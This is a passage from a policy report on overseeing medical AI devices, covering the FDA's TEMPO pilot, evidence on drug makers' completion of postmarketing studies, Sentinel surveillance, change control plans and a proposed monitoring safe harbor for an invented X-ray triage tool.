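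TEMPO does not protect companies from private lawsuits. The FDA promises only not to enforce certain rules, so a patient harmed by one of these devices can still sue, and the patient's lawyer might point out that the FDA had never found the device effective. Companies have joined anyway, and Limbic submitted over 100 pages of documents to get in. Earlier access to Medicare patients was apparently enough of a reward. A legislature that can offer faster access to a market may therefore not need to offer a liability shield as well.

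### Between full review and none

Besides granting the petition or keeping the existing 510(k) process, a regulator could ask for a smaller test before sale, allow a staged release, or exempt only low-risk uses.

Harrison.ai itself now wants the FDA to rely mainly on standalone studies, which run the software on images whose true diagnosis is already known. These are smaller than the multi-reader studies a company may have to run to show that AI helps radiologists, in which several radiologists interpret the same images with and without the AI. The American College of Radiology made a similar suggestion for exempt devices, provided that only doctors qualified to read the images unaided could use them.

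Standalone studies cost less, but they do not show whether radiologists trust the AI too much or ignore it. This limitation matters less for a triage tool, which does most of its work before a radiologist opens the image.

A company could spend some of the savings on testing at more sites. Suppose the maker of the invented X-ray tool gathered its 300 true cases from 30 randomly chosen hospitals instead of four, with ten cases from each. The chance of including none of the ten hospitals where the tool does worse would fall from 65% to about 2%. Ten cases are too few to judge any single hospital, but the company could group the results by type of scanner. If older scanners were the cause, and three of the affected hospitals were in the study, the tool would miss four or five of their 30 cases, when the company expected it to miss one or two. That would be a reason to investigate before sale,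 though not proof of a fault.

Staged release limits how many people a product can harm while the evidence is still coming in. In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with the telehealth company Doctronic that uses a version of it. The agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for some common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Under the announced terms, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Utah could waive only its own rules, since a state cannot waive the FDA's.

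Reviewing 250 renewals will catch common errors but may well miss rare ones. By the rule of three, if the physicians found no dangerous renewal among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Physicians would need to keep checking a sample after the first stage. They should also review the requests that the AI refused, because running out of a needed drug can also harm a patient.

For the X-ray tool, the first stage might be 20 randomly chosen hospitals that check every X-ray for a year. This group would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten hospitals where the tool does worse. On average it would include two, and the tool would miss about 20 more collapsed lungs at those two than it should, compared with 100 if all the hospitals had started at once. The other 80 hospitals could serve as a comparison group. The main drawback is that their patients would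 wait a year for a tool that might help them. The regulator would also have to control the choice of hospitals, since a company choosing for itself would probably start where it expected the tool to do well.

The industry group AdvaMed (2026) supports exempting low-risk uses, specifically Class II devices that do not need a 510(k) submission to be reasonably safe and effective, partly because this would free the FDA to concentrate on riskier products. Deciding what counts as low risk is difficult. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI suggests rating a product partly by how independently it acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA compares its approach to premarket testing to the way doctors qualify, in that the AI would first take benchmark tests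 and a clinical study would then confirm the results. The paper does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for any of this, and it drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

A miss by the X-ray tool can do lasting harm, even though the tool only reorders a queue and could pass for a low-risk product. An exemption would therefore have to define risk by the worst likely result of an error as well as by what the software does. For a tool like this one, the FDA could reasonably waive a multi-reader study, but it should still examine the standalone results and the monitoring plan before any hospital uses the tool.

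## Setting study duties that get done: evidence from drugs

The companies in TEMPO owe the FDA data they have yet to collect, and any developer that joined a monitoring safe harbor would also owe data it had yet to collect. Drug makers have owed the FDA such studies for decades. Several research teams have counted how many of those studies companies finished, and the counts offer evidence on how to write a duty that companies will carry out.

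Drug studies are an imperfect guide to AI monitoring. Trials of a drug already on sale often struggle to recruit because patients can get the drug without joining, whereas software can log every use without enrolling anyone. But most drug studies end, while monitoring has to continue for as long as hospitals use the tool.

### What the FDA can require of a drug maker

A postmarketing requirement is a study that the FDA legally obliges a company to carry out after approval. A postmarketing commitment is one that the company agrees to in writing but is not legally required to do. From 1990 to 2004, about 90% of these studies were commitments (Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019, *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*). In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which lets the agency require a study of a serious risk, either at approval or later if a new risk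 appears. Of the 110 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one requirement.

The FDA can also require studies in children, and studies of drugs it approved on animal evidence because human trials would have been unethical. Finally, it can require studies under accelerated approval, which it created in 1992 for serious diseases. This lets a company sell a drug if it improves a surrogate measure, such as tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Of all the drug rules, this one most resembles a waiver that lets an AI company sell first and collect the evidence afterwards.

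### How many studies companies finish

*New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), a systematic review, covered 27 journal articles, five reports by Congress's audit office and 29 FDA notices and reviews. It found that companies completed no more than two-thirds of either their requirements or their commitments. They completed a larger share of the commitments, even though only requirements are legally binding. One likely reason is that the FDA uses its legal power for the studies companies are least willing to do, such as trials in children.

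*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017), the best-known count, followed 614 studies that companies took on in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of them, had not started 20%, and were still working on or had delayed 25%, according to the passage Mezher (2017) quotes in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*.

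FDA officials replied that 88% of requirements were on schedule in 2015. They objected that the researchers had mixed requirements with commitments and ignored justified delays. They also said the 20% included studies that companies might have started and later ended, and studies the FDA had released them from. These are fair objections to the 20%. But the 88% doesn't contradict the 54%, because a study can be on schedule before it has begun.

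The table shows where the study duties set in fiscal year 2018 stood on September 30, 2024. The data come from the FDA's latest annual *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, for fiscal year 2024.

| Status | Requirements (316) | Commitments (100) | How the FDA counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled: the FDA accepted the final report | 112 (35%) | 69 | Closed |
| Released: the FDA dropped the duty | 64 (20%) | 13 | Closed |
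| Submitted: the FDA has the final report | 19 (6%) | 6 | Open, on schedule |
| Ongoing | 33 (10%) | 2 | Open, on schedule |
| Pending: not started, start date not yet passed | 13 (4%) | 0 | Open, on schedule |
| Delayed | 75 (24%) | 10 | Open, off schedule |

Across all years, companies had 1,636 open requirements, and 70% were on schedule. More than half of these on-schedule studies had not started. New requirements raise the percentage because a company can hardly be late in the first year. Among the open requirements from 2018, only 46% were on schedule. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, mistakenly reported the overall figure as showing that most manufacturers "met" their requirements.

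Whether a study is "on schedule" also depends on how much time the FDA allows. Woloshin and colleagues gave the example of a one-year study of the diabetes drug Welchol in children. The FDA allowed six years for it and later added four more, The Rheumatologist reports. When the agency extends the deadline for a pediatric study, it treats the new date as the original one, so the study stops counting as late. Other studies remain "delayed" even if the FDA has agreed that the company needs more time.

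The "closed" category can also mislead, because it includes studies that the FDA released companies from doing. When the 2007 law took effect, companies owed the FDA's drug center 1,553 studies. The FDA's *Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that 98% were closed by the end of 2024. Companies had fulfilled 72%, and the FDA had released them from 26%. The agency releases a company when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the drug has left the market, and it sometimes issues a revised requirement instead. A release is not always a failure, but it means nobody got the data the FDA first asked for.

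A recent study by Maximilian Siebert of the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science and colleagues found a much better record. Among 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, they identified 88 safety or efficacy trials that companies owed. Companies had completed 76 of them (86%) by the end of 2023 and published results from 67, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

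Those 88 trials are a small part of what the FDA requires of companies. The agency has set about 300 requirements a year since 2018, though many are not clinical trials. Siebert and colleagues found trials for only 59 of the 370 drugs, whereas nearly nine in ten of the drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 had some kind of requirement. Completing a trial also does not fulfill a requirement until the FDA accepts the report. The study suggests that companies usually finish clinical trials that outsiders can identify, but it provides little evidence about other requirements.

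The main concern with confirmatory trials is lateness. Anjali Deshmukh of Georgia State University and colleagues followed 177 trials for drug uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to mid-2021. Eglovitch (2023), in *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late*, reports that 54% of the trials missed their due date, and that the share was 93% for trials outside cancer.

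### What patients learned, and when

Late studies matter because approval leaves a lot unknown. Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. The agency took action over new safety problems with 32% of them (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). There were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug label) and 59 safety communications. Drugs with accelerated approval had more of these problems than others. The median time from approval to the first problem was 4.2 years (Medical Xpress, 2017).

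Downing and colleagues counted safety problems from every source, so their figures do not show how many were found through required studies. A later review of 560 drugs, described in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, gives some reason for doubt. It found that the 2007 law made no significant difference to the overall time before the FDA's first safety action, though some kinds of action came sooner. The systematic review is more encouraging, finding that over half of the studies companies owed produced new information for doctors or led to regulatory action, such as a label change.

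The drug Tavneos shows what can happen when a safety study runs late. The FDA approved it in 2021 for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data were limited. The agency required a further safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the study had enrolled 21 by the fall of 2025. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the harms the study was supposed to measure.

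Confirmatory trials have shown that some cancer drugs do not help patients as their makers hoped. In June 2020 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that had grown after chemotherapy, because the drug shrank tumors. The confirmatory trial randomly assigned 724 patients to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of Zepzelca with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on chemotherapy, though patients on Zepzelca alone had fewer serious side effects (35% against 64%). The FDA withdrew approval for this use on September 30, 2026, more than six years after granting it (Attobrah 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

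*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traced all 166 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had gained full approval from the FDA, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were unresolved. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the full approvals showed that patients lived significantly longer.

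The drugs with the best results tended to get those results first. Drugs that extended life took a median of 2.2 years to reach full approval, compared with 3.7 years for the others. If AI developers behave in the same way, the first results reported under a safe harbor will come disproportionately from tools that work well, so a regulator should treat a late report as a warning about the tool.

Selling drugs before confirmatory trials are finished has also helped many patients. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare received cancer drugs under accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. About 17% of them took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn, and 45% took one that extended life. The researchers estimated that early access added about 76,000 years of life in total and cost Medicare $20.1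 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Doctors could not be sure in advance which three those would be, so the program's value depends heavily on how quickly confirmatory trials identify the good drugs.

### Rare penalties and the 2022 reform

A company that misses a deadline for a required safety study breaks the law unless it shows good cause. The FDA can send a warning letter, fine the company or take other enforcement action. The statute allows fines of up to $10 million in a single proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. But by September 2017, ten years after getting this power, the agency had not fined anyone for a late study. Mezher searched the agency's warning letters since 2012 and found one about a late study, sent to Merck over the diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet. The FDA said its practice was to let companies correct the problem voluntarily first.

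Withdrawal is a stronger threat, but it is slow. For the 30 cancer uses that left the market, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years. If a company refuses to withdraw a drug, the FDA has to go through a formal process to withdraw the approval. The agency asked Amgen to take Tavneos off the market, and Amgen declined, according to Citeline's *Post-Marketing Regulation & Studies*. In April 2026 the FDA published a proposal to withdraw the drug's approval.

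The FDA also has good reason to hesitate before withdrawing a drug over a late study, because patients who may be benefiting would lose their treatment even though the company was at fault. Companies presumably know this, which makes the threat less convincing. A safe harbor offers a better penalty, because if a developer loses its legal protection, hospitals can keep using the tool and patients regain their full right to sue.

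In December 2022 Congress strengthened the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" after approval. Companies must report on each trial about every six months, instead of once a year, and the FDA can set enrollment targets as well as a completion date. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

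Part of the case for starting studies early comes from cancer drugs. Tibau and colleagues found that the median time to full approval was 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at initial approval, compared with 5.6 years when it was not. Some of this gap may exist because companies start sooner when they expect a drug to succeed. But the gap was similar when the researchers included withdrawn drugs (3.0 years against 6.0), so confidence in the drug is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Starting early also avoids the recruitment problem, since patients who want the drug before approval have to join a trial to get it.

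It is too soon to tell how much the reform has achieved. In September 2024, 17% of open requirements for accelerated approvals were off schedule, compared with 25% of those for safety studies and 41% of those for pediatric studies. The stricter rules may have contributed to the lower rate for accelerated approvals, but so may the difference between cancer trials and other research. Much also depends on the FDA's willingness to act, because most of its new powers are discretionary, according to an expert quoted in a KMUW radio report (2023).

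Companies failed to send 101 of the 750 annual status reports due in fiscal year 2024, or 13%. The share was 7% two years earlier, according to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for 2022. When a status report is missing, the FDA classifies the study by the latest information it has, so a study can remain "ongoing" in the statistics after the company has stopped reporting on it.

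### Searching records without the maker's help

The 2007 law also required the FDA to build a surveillance system that would not depend on drug makers. That system, Sentinel, searches records that insurers and health systems already hold. Each organization keeps its own records in a common format. When the FDA has a question about a drug, it sends every organization the same computer program, which they run on their own records before returning summary results.

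Sentinel is an active system, meaning that the FDA searches records for harm instead of waiting for reports. The records also show how many people took the drug, so the agency can calculate how often harm occurs. In 2012 the agency used a pilot version to investigate many reports of bleeding in people taking dabigatran, then a new blood thinner. It found that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more than new users of warfarin, the older drug. There were probably so many reports because doctors were watching the new drug closely.

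A quick comparison like this can miss differences between the patients who get each drug. In 2014, a larger FDA study of Medicare patients adjusted for such differences and found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but more in the stomach and intestines.

Sentinel works best when a harm appears soon after treatment and has a clear billing code, and when the records identify the product. It is less useful for harms that take many years to appear, because people change insurers, or for symptoms that doctors rarely record. Under the 2007 law, the FDA can require a safety study only if it decides that reports of side effects and Sentinel's searches are not enough to assess the risk. A safe harbor could use the same rule, so that developers pay only for data that a regulator cannot get more cheaply.

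That would still leave developers of AI tools with most of the work. In the invented X-ray example, an insurer's records would show that a patient had a chest X-ray and later received treatment for a collapsed lung. They would not normally show which software and version had sorted the queue, whether it had flagged the X-ray or how long the patient had waited. Hospitals would have to record these details in a standard form before anyone could search for them.

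*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a proposal from the Paragon Health Institute, would extend the Sentinel approach to AI. Hospitals that use the same device would contribute summary data to a shared registry, and software would extract the data from their health records. The FDA would set the goals, and hospitals, developers and technology companies would run the system. The registry would be less independent than Sentinel, because the companies under scrutiny would help run it.

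Participation would also be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect developers to join partly to avoid device failures that lead to lawsuits. A liability shield would weaken that motive, so a legislature that offered one should make contributing data a condition of the protection.

### Ordering a device maker to collect data

Section 522 lets the FDA order surveillance of devices, much as it can require studies of drugs. It covers moderate- and high-risk devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, and some others, such as long-term implants. The X-ray tool would probably qualify. After receiving an order, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to begin surveillance.

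For AI, the biggest weakness is the time limit. The FDA can normally order no more than 36 months of surveillance unless the manufacturer agrees to a longer period. If a hospital replaced its scanners in the fourth year and the tool's sensitivity fell, the surveillance might already have ended. Coleman and Pencina add that the FDA has called its section 522 authority limited and said it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. A safe harbor could cover the later years by requiring monitoring for as long as the developer wants protection.

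### Writing the duty into a safe harbor

The cancer trials support withholding legal protection until a developer has delivered its first year of complete figures. A developer that wanted protection early would then have a reason to start monitoring quickly, whereas under a section 522 order it could wait more than a year to start.

The duty must also be specific enough to enforce. Wallach and colleagues looked at how FDA approval letters described 33 new clinical trials that companies had committed to run. The median description was 42 words long. For 32 of the trials, readers could not tell how many patients the company had to enroll, and for 30 they could not tell what it had to measure. A safe harbor should state the number of cases, how the true answer will be established, and when the figures are due.

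Intermediate deadlines would reveal failing studies sooner. If the FDA had required Tavneos's maker to enroll 100 patients within two years, for example, it would have been clear long before 2025 that the study was failing. Woloshin and colleagues suggest basing deadlines on how long similar studies have taken, which would have ruled out allowing six years for a one-year trial.

Outsiders need to see whether a company has met its deadlines. The FDA lists these studies in a public database but removes each one about a year after closing it. Wallach and colleagues could find no up-to-date or final status for 12 of the 27 new trials whose status the agency had to publish. Woloshin and colleagues said that Novo Nordisk had not submitted a plan for a cancer registry of people taking its drug Victoza, and the FDA listed the registry as delayed. The company responded with a link showing that enrollment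 had begun in 2012. The FDA's annual reports are also slow, with figures for September 2024 published in April 2026.

A safe harbor could include a public register showing, for each hospital, when the figures were due, when they arrived and what they were. If the regulator released a developer from a duty, it would give the reason in the register. Woloshin and colleagues found that the FDA had sometimes given no reason when it released drug companies from theirs.

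With such a register, protection could lapse automatically. The drug record suggests that a regulator with a choice will seldom punish a late study, and a short-staffed one may not notice it. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Under an automatic rule, the agency would not have to act. A court would compare the date of the injury with the dates in the register.

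Here is how the rule might work for the invented X-ray tool.

| When | What the developer owes for each hospital | If it does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Before protection begins | An approved plan and one full year of figures | No protection at that hospital |
| Every six months | Running totals of X-rays, true cases and misses | The register marks the hospital as late |
| March 31 each year | Complete figures for the previous calendar year | From April 1, patients injured there can recover full damages |
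| When overdue figures arrive | Nothing further | Protection resumes, but only for later injuries |

The developer would need some allowance for delays it could not prevent, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. The regulator could grant one short extension and publish its reason. Without a limit, extensions could become as generous as they were for Welchol.

The rule should not penalize a developer for the regulator's delays. In September 2024, companies had submitted final reports for 185 open drug study requirements, but the FDA had not finished reviewing them. Protection should therefore depend on when the developer delivers its figures, and continue while the regulator reviews them. If the regulator later finds that the figures were false or incomplete, the developer should lose protection retroactively to the original due date. Someone would still have to audit the figures, because meeting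 a deadline doesn't show that they are accurate.

Losing the protection automatically penalizes a developer only as much as the protection is worth. At each of the 90 hospitals where the hypothetical tool works well, the protection saves the developer only about $2,000 a year more than checking costs. A modest rise in checking costs could lead the developer to let the protection lapse at all 90. The regulator would then lose the figures it needs for comparison with the other ten hospitals, unless it could order the checking and was willing to do so.

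## Covering changes to the model: the FDA's change control plans

A year of figures from a hospital describes a single version of the hypothetical X-ray tool only if the developer doesn't update the software that year. If the developer releases an update every three months, each hospital sees about 25 true cases on each version instead of 100. To limit mistaken investigations to about one hospital where the tool works well, a regulator would have to set its threshold at five misses per version. It would then catch about three of the ten hospitals where the tool does worse, compared with nine when one version runs all year.

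Combining the data from all four versions would restore the numbers, but the total means little unless the versions behave alike. One update might fix the fault with older scanners, and the next might introduce a new one. The drafters of a safe harbor also have to decide what happens to legal protection when the software changes. If every update restarted the qualifying year, a developer that retrained its tool to fix the fault with older scanners would lose its protection.

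The FDA's predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) deal with a similar problem by setting out in advance which changes a manufacturer may make to its model and how it must test them.

### What goes into a plan

A device maker normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024, the median time from submission to clearance was 151 days, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). Waiting about five months for each such change is impractical for a company that improves its software every few months.

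The FDA proposed the plans in 2019, and in December 2022 Congress gave them a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Once the FDA authorizes a plan, the maker can make the changes in it without a new 510(k) submission or, for devices with premarket approval, a supplement to the approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

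A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from more types of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients the device already serves. The description also states how often the maker expects to update the software, whether updates install automatically, and whether every site will get the same version.

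The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Before making a change, the maker sets acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must achieve. The maker should keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and the test data should generally come from sites that did not supply training data. The maker should also compare each new version with both the original and the latest version. Otherwise, a tool that lost three points of sensitivity in each of three updates could fall from 95% to 86% without any single drop looking serious.

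In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device submission. If the maker does not correct faults in the plan, the agency can still authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan. The authorization letter includes the plan's title and version number, which should prevent arguments about what the maker agreed to.

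### Which changes still need a new submission

One hypothetical device in the guidance analyzes images of skin lesions to help primary care providers with diagnosis. The maker tested it with one camera and now wants it to run on phones and tablets. Its plan sets minimum specifications for the camera and a minimum performance on a stated test. Two smartphones meet the specifications, and the software does as well on them as it did with the original camera. The maker can add those phones without a new submission, though it should document the change, update the labeling and tell users.

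The same maker would need a new submission to use heat-sensing cameras, because the plan did not include them. It would also need one for a version that patients use themselves, which would bring risks the plan did not address.

Even a listed change can fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the agreed method. In another of the guidance's examples, a company retrains its ventilator-setting software for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to change its method for determining the correct answer, so the company needs to make a new submission.

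In another example, which closely resembles the invented X-ray tool, software flags chest X-rays that seem to show a misplaced feeding tube, and its maker trains it to spot collapsed lungs as well. The new function needs a new submission even though it is as accurate as the old one. However, a plan could cover retraining the invented tool for older scanners.

### What the maker and the FDA exchange

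A maker that follows a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the FDA has already reviewed avoids repeat submissions. The PCCP is therefore a regulatory safe harbor, but one that keeps premarket review in place. The FDA suggested these plans to Harrison.ai when it refused the company an exemption. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA can generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek an injunction. The guidance grants no immunity from lawsuits.

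Under the guidance, the maker still produces the information it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its own records. The maker should also tell users how the current version performs. The FDA may see only a summary of the changes, and only when the maker next has to file a submission for another reason. A plan could therefore lead to better software while giving the agency less data than a series of submissions would.

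In the guidance, the FDA addresses monitoring mostly by asking the maker questions. It asks how the maker will track adverse events for each update, as well as misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events. It also asks whether the maker will monitor real-world performance and, if not, why that is unnecessary. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the 2023 draft recommended real-world monitoring, whereas the final text recommends surveillance plans that "may include" it. Baumhardt thinks the new wording suggests a more formal approach, but it also lets makers argue that they need no real-world monitoring.

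The testing rules also have a gap. A maker should not release a version that fails its test, but it may test again if its own investigation finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan. For 72% of the 43, the public summary covered all four elements that the researchers examined: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that 70% of the devices with a notification plan relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, and only 30% on writing to users directly. A radiologist who has used a tool for two years may never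 reread its instructions, and so could miss a change announced there.

The study of devices authorized in 2024 found a much higher share, 28 of 168 (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile, because 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 combined. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review that runs to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 radiology devices that the 2024 study counted for that year alone. Poor records may partly explain the discrepancies, since the FDA's database and the individual summaries did not match for nine of the 34 devices. On any of these counts, at least five in six new AI devices had no plan.

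The radiology review also scored each public summary out of eight for completeness. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. The summaries did not describe continuous monitoring or state how much drift would lead the maker to retrain its model. Makers may have given the FDA these details privately, but hospitals that haven't seen a maker's threshold cannot hold the maker to it.

### Why uptake is low

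Dabek and colleagues conclude that the barriers are still unidentified. The best-supported explanation is that the plans are new. The FDA finalized its guidance in December 2024, and about two-thirds of the radiology plans came in 2025. MiRa Jacobs, an FDA digital health official, also said the plans were in their early stages, according to Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI*.

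Inexperience seems a less likely cause, because Dabek and colleagues found that the process was generally accessible to makers with different levels of experience. Baumhardt regrets that makers cannot get their first plan through a Special 510(k), a simpler route for some changes to a company's own device. That rule is probably a minor cause, because only 20 of the 159 AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 used the special route.

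Other explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured them. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to the work needed up front and to uncertainty about how many and what kinds of changes a plan can include. It adds that the FDA advises each maker separately, which could produce inconsistent answers and put some companies off. The researchers who studied the 2024 devices suggest that makers are unsure how to manage changing models under the FDA's expectations. Many makers may also not expect to make changes big enough to need a plan, in which case low uptake would be less of a worry.

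### One published update

Fibresolve analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024 together with a change control plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report on version 2, an update made under that plan. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software reverts to version 1 when any of these is missing.

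The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 identified 34 of the 83 (41.0%) and version 2 identified 37 (44.6%). Among the other 217 patients, false alarms fell from 29 to 26. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

To pass, version 2 had to meet the minimum results set for the original device. The researchers also had to rule out a drop of more than ten percentage points in sensitivity or specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears). That limit is generous for software with 41% sensitivity, because a ten-point drop would lose about a quarter of the cases it finds.

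Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair. But the patients came from registries and trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018, so the results are weak evidence of how either version performs with today's patients and scanners. Each reuse of a test set also increases the risk that developers will tune the software to it.

The study shows that a maker can carry out a planned update and publish the comparison, but it contains no data from clinical use. No published study yet shows that change control plans have improved how AI devices perform on patients in practice, or reports monitoring data gathered under a plan.

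### Frequent changes and other companies' models

A change control plan works best for a product that changes occasionally, in ways its maker can foresee. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and for updates that differ between sites, but both would make monitoring harder. If each of the 100 hospitals had its own version of the X-ray tool, results from one hospital would be of little use in judging the tool at the others.

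Plans are even less suitable for a device that depends on another company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model. The device maker may not know what the model's developer will change, or when, so it cannot describe the change in advance. None of the guidance's six examples involves such a model. The review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not blanket permission to replace the model or let it learn by itself.

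Testing is also harder. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that generative devices may accept open-ended inputs. A fixed set of test questions covers only a small part of what users might ask.

A device maker could solve part of the problem by contract. The model's developer would agree to keep a fixed version available, and the device maker would move to a newer version only after that version had passed the agreed tests. If the developer withdrew the old version before then, the device maker would have to either run an untested model or turn its product off.

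The FDA has not decided how to handle these products. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the August 2026 discussion paper as a request for early input that proposes no change in policy. One idea in the paper is to monitor the underlying model as well as the device maker's own, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. Another, HLTH (2026) reports, would let model developers give the FDA confidential files on their models' training, limitations and safety measures, which device makers could cite. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. Such files could help the FDA assess a new version of a model, but filing would be voluntary, and the files would be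 useful only if the developer kept them current.

The FDA is also considering a trade similar to a monitoring safe harbor, in which it would accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the AI's output. Lenz thinks change control plans could help, but notes that current quality rules call for retesting when the design changes, which would not catch drift between changes. A safe harbor for these systems should therefore require tests on a fixed schedule as well as after each update.

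Lenz also observes that the FDA has been reluctant to make such trades, even where its guidance allows them. There is no record to judge by for generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way, and the generative products in the TEMPO pilot lack FDA authorization.

### Clauses a safe harbor could borrow

Four parts of a change control plan would be useful in a monitoring safe harbor, with stricter terms.

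| Clause | What the FDA's guidance recommends or asks | Stricter terms for the invented X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-agreed test | The maker describes its test data and methods before it makes the change | The regulator holds the test X-rays, includes some from older scanners, and replaces part of the set each year |
| Acceptance limits | The maker sets its own criteria, which the FDA reviews | Sensitivity no more than three points below the original version's, and at least 90% on each type of scanner |
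| Version records | The maker documents each change and tells users about it | The log entry for every X-ray includes the version number, and the public register gives results by version |
| Rollback | The maker is asked whether it has criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version | The hospital returns to the previous version if misses pass a set threshold |

If a new version passed the test, the developer would keep its protection, and the hospital's earlier figures would still count toward the qualifying year. If the version failed, or the developer released it without testing, the developer would have no protection for injuries it caused until that version had a full year of its own figures. Under this rule, the developer could retrain the tool for older scanners without losing protection, as long as the tool did not get worse elsewhere.

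Rollback should be a separate decision for each hospital, because an update that causes trouble at one site may have fixed a fault at another. For a device built on another company's model, rollback also depends on a contract that keeps the old model available. A version that passes a central test may still need a check at each site, because the test cannot reproduce every hospital's scanners and working habits.

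## Requiring each site to test the system on its own cases

Local validation means testing a system on a hospital's own cases, both before staff rely on it and at intervals afterwards. It can find faults that affect only a few hospitals, which a central test or a national average may miss. But it adds work for every hospital, and many see too few cases to learn much from their own results.

### The Epic sepsis model

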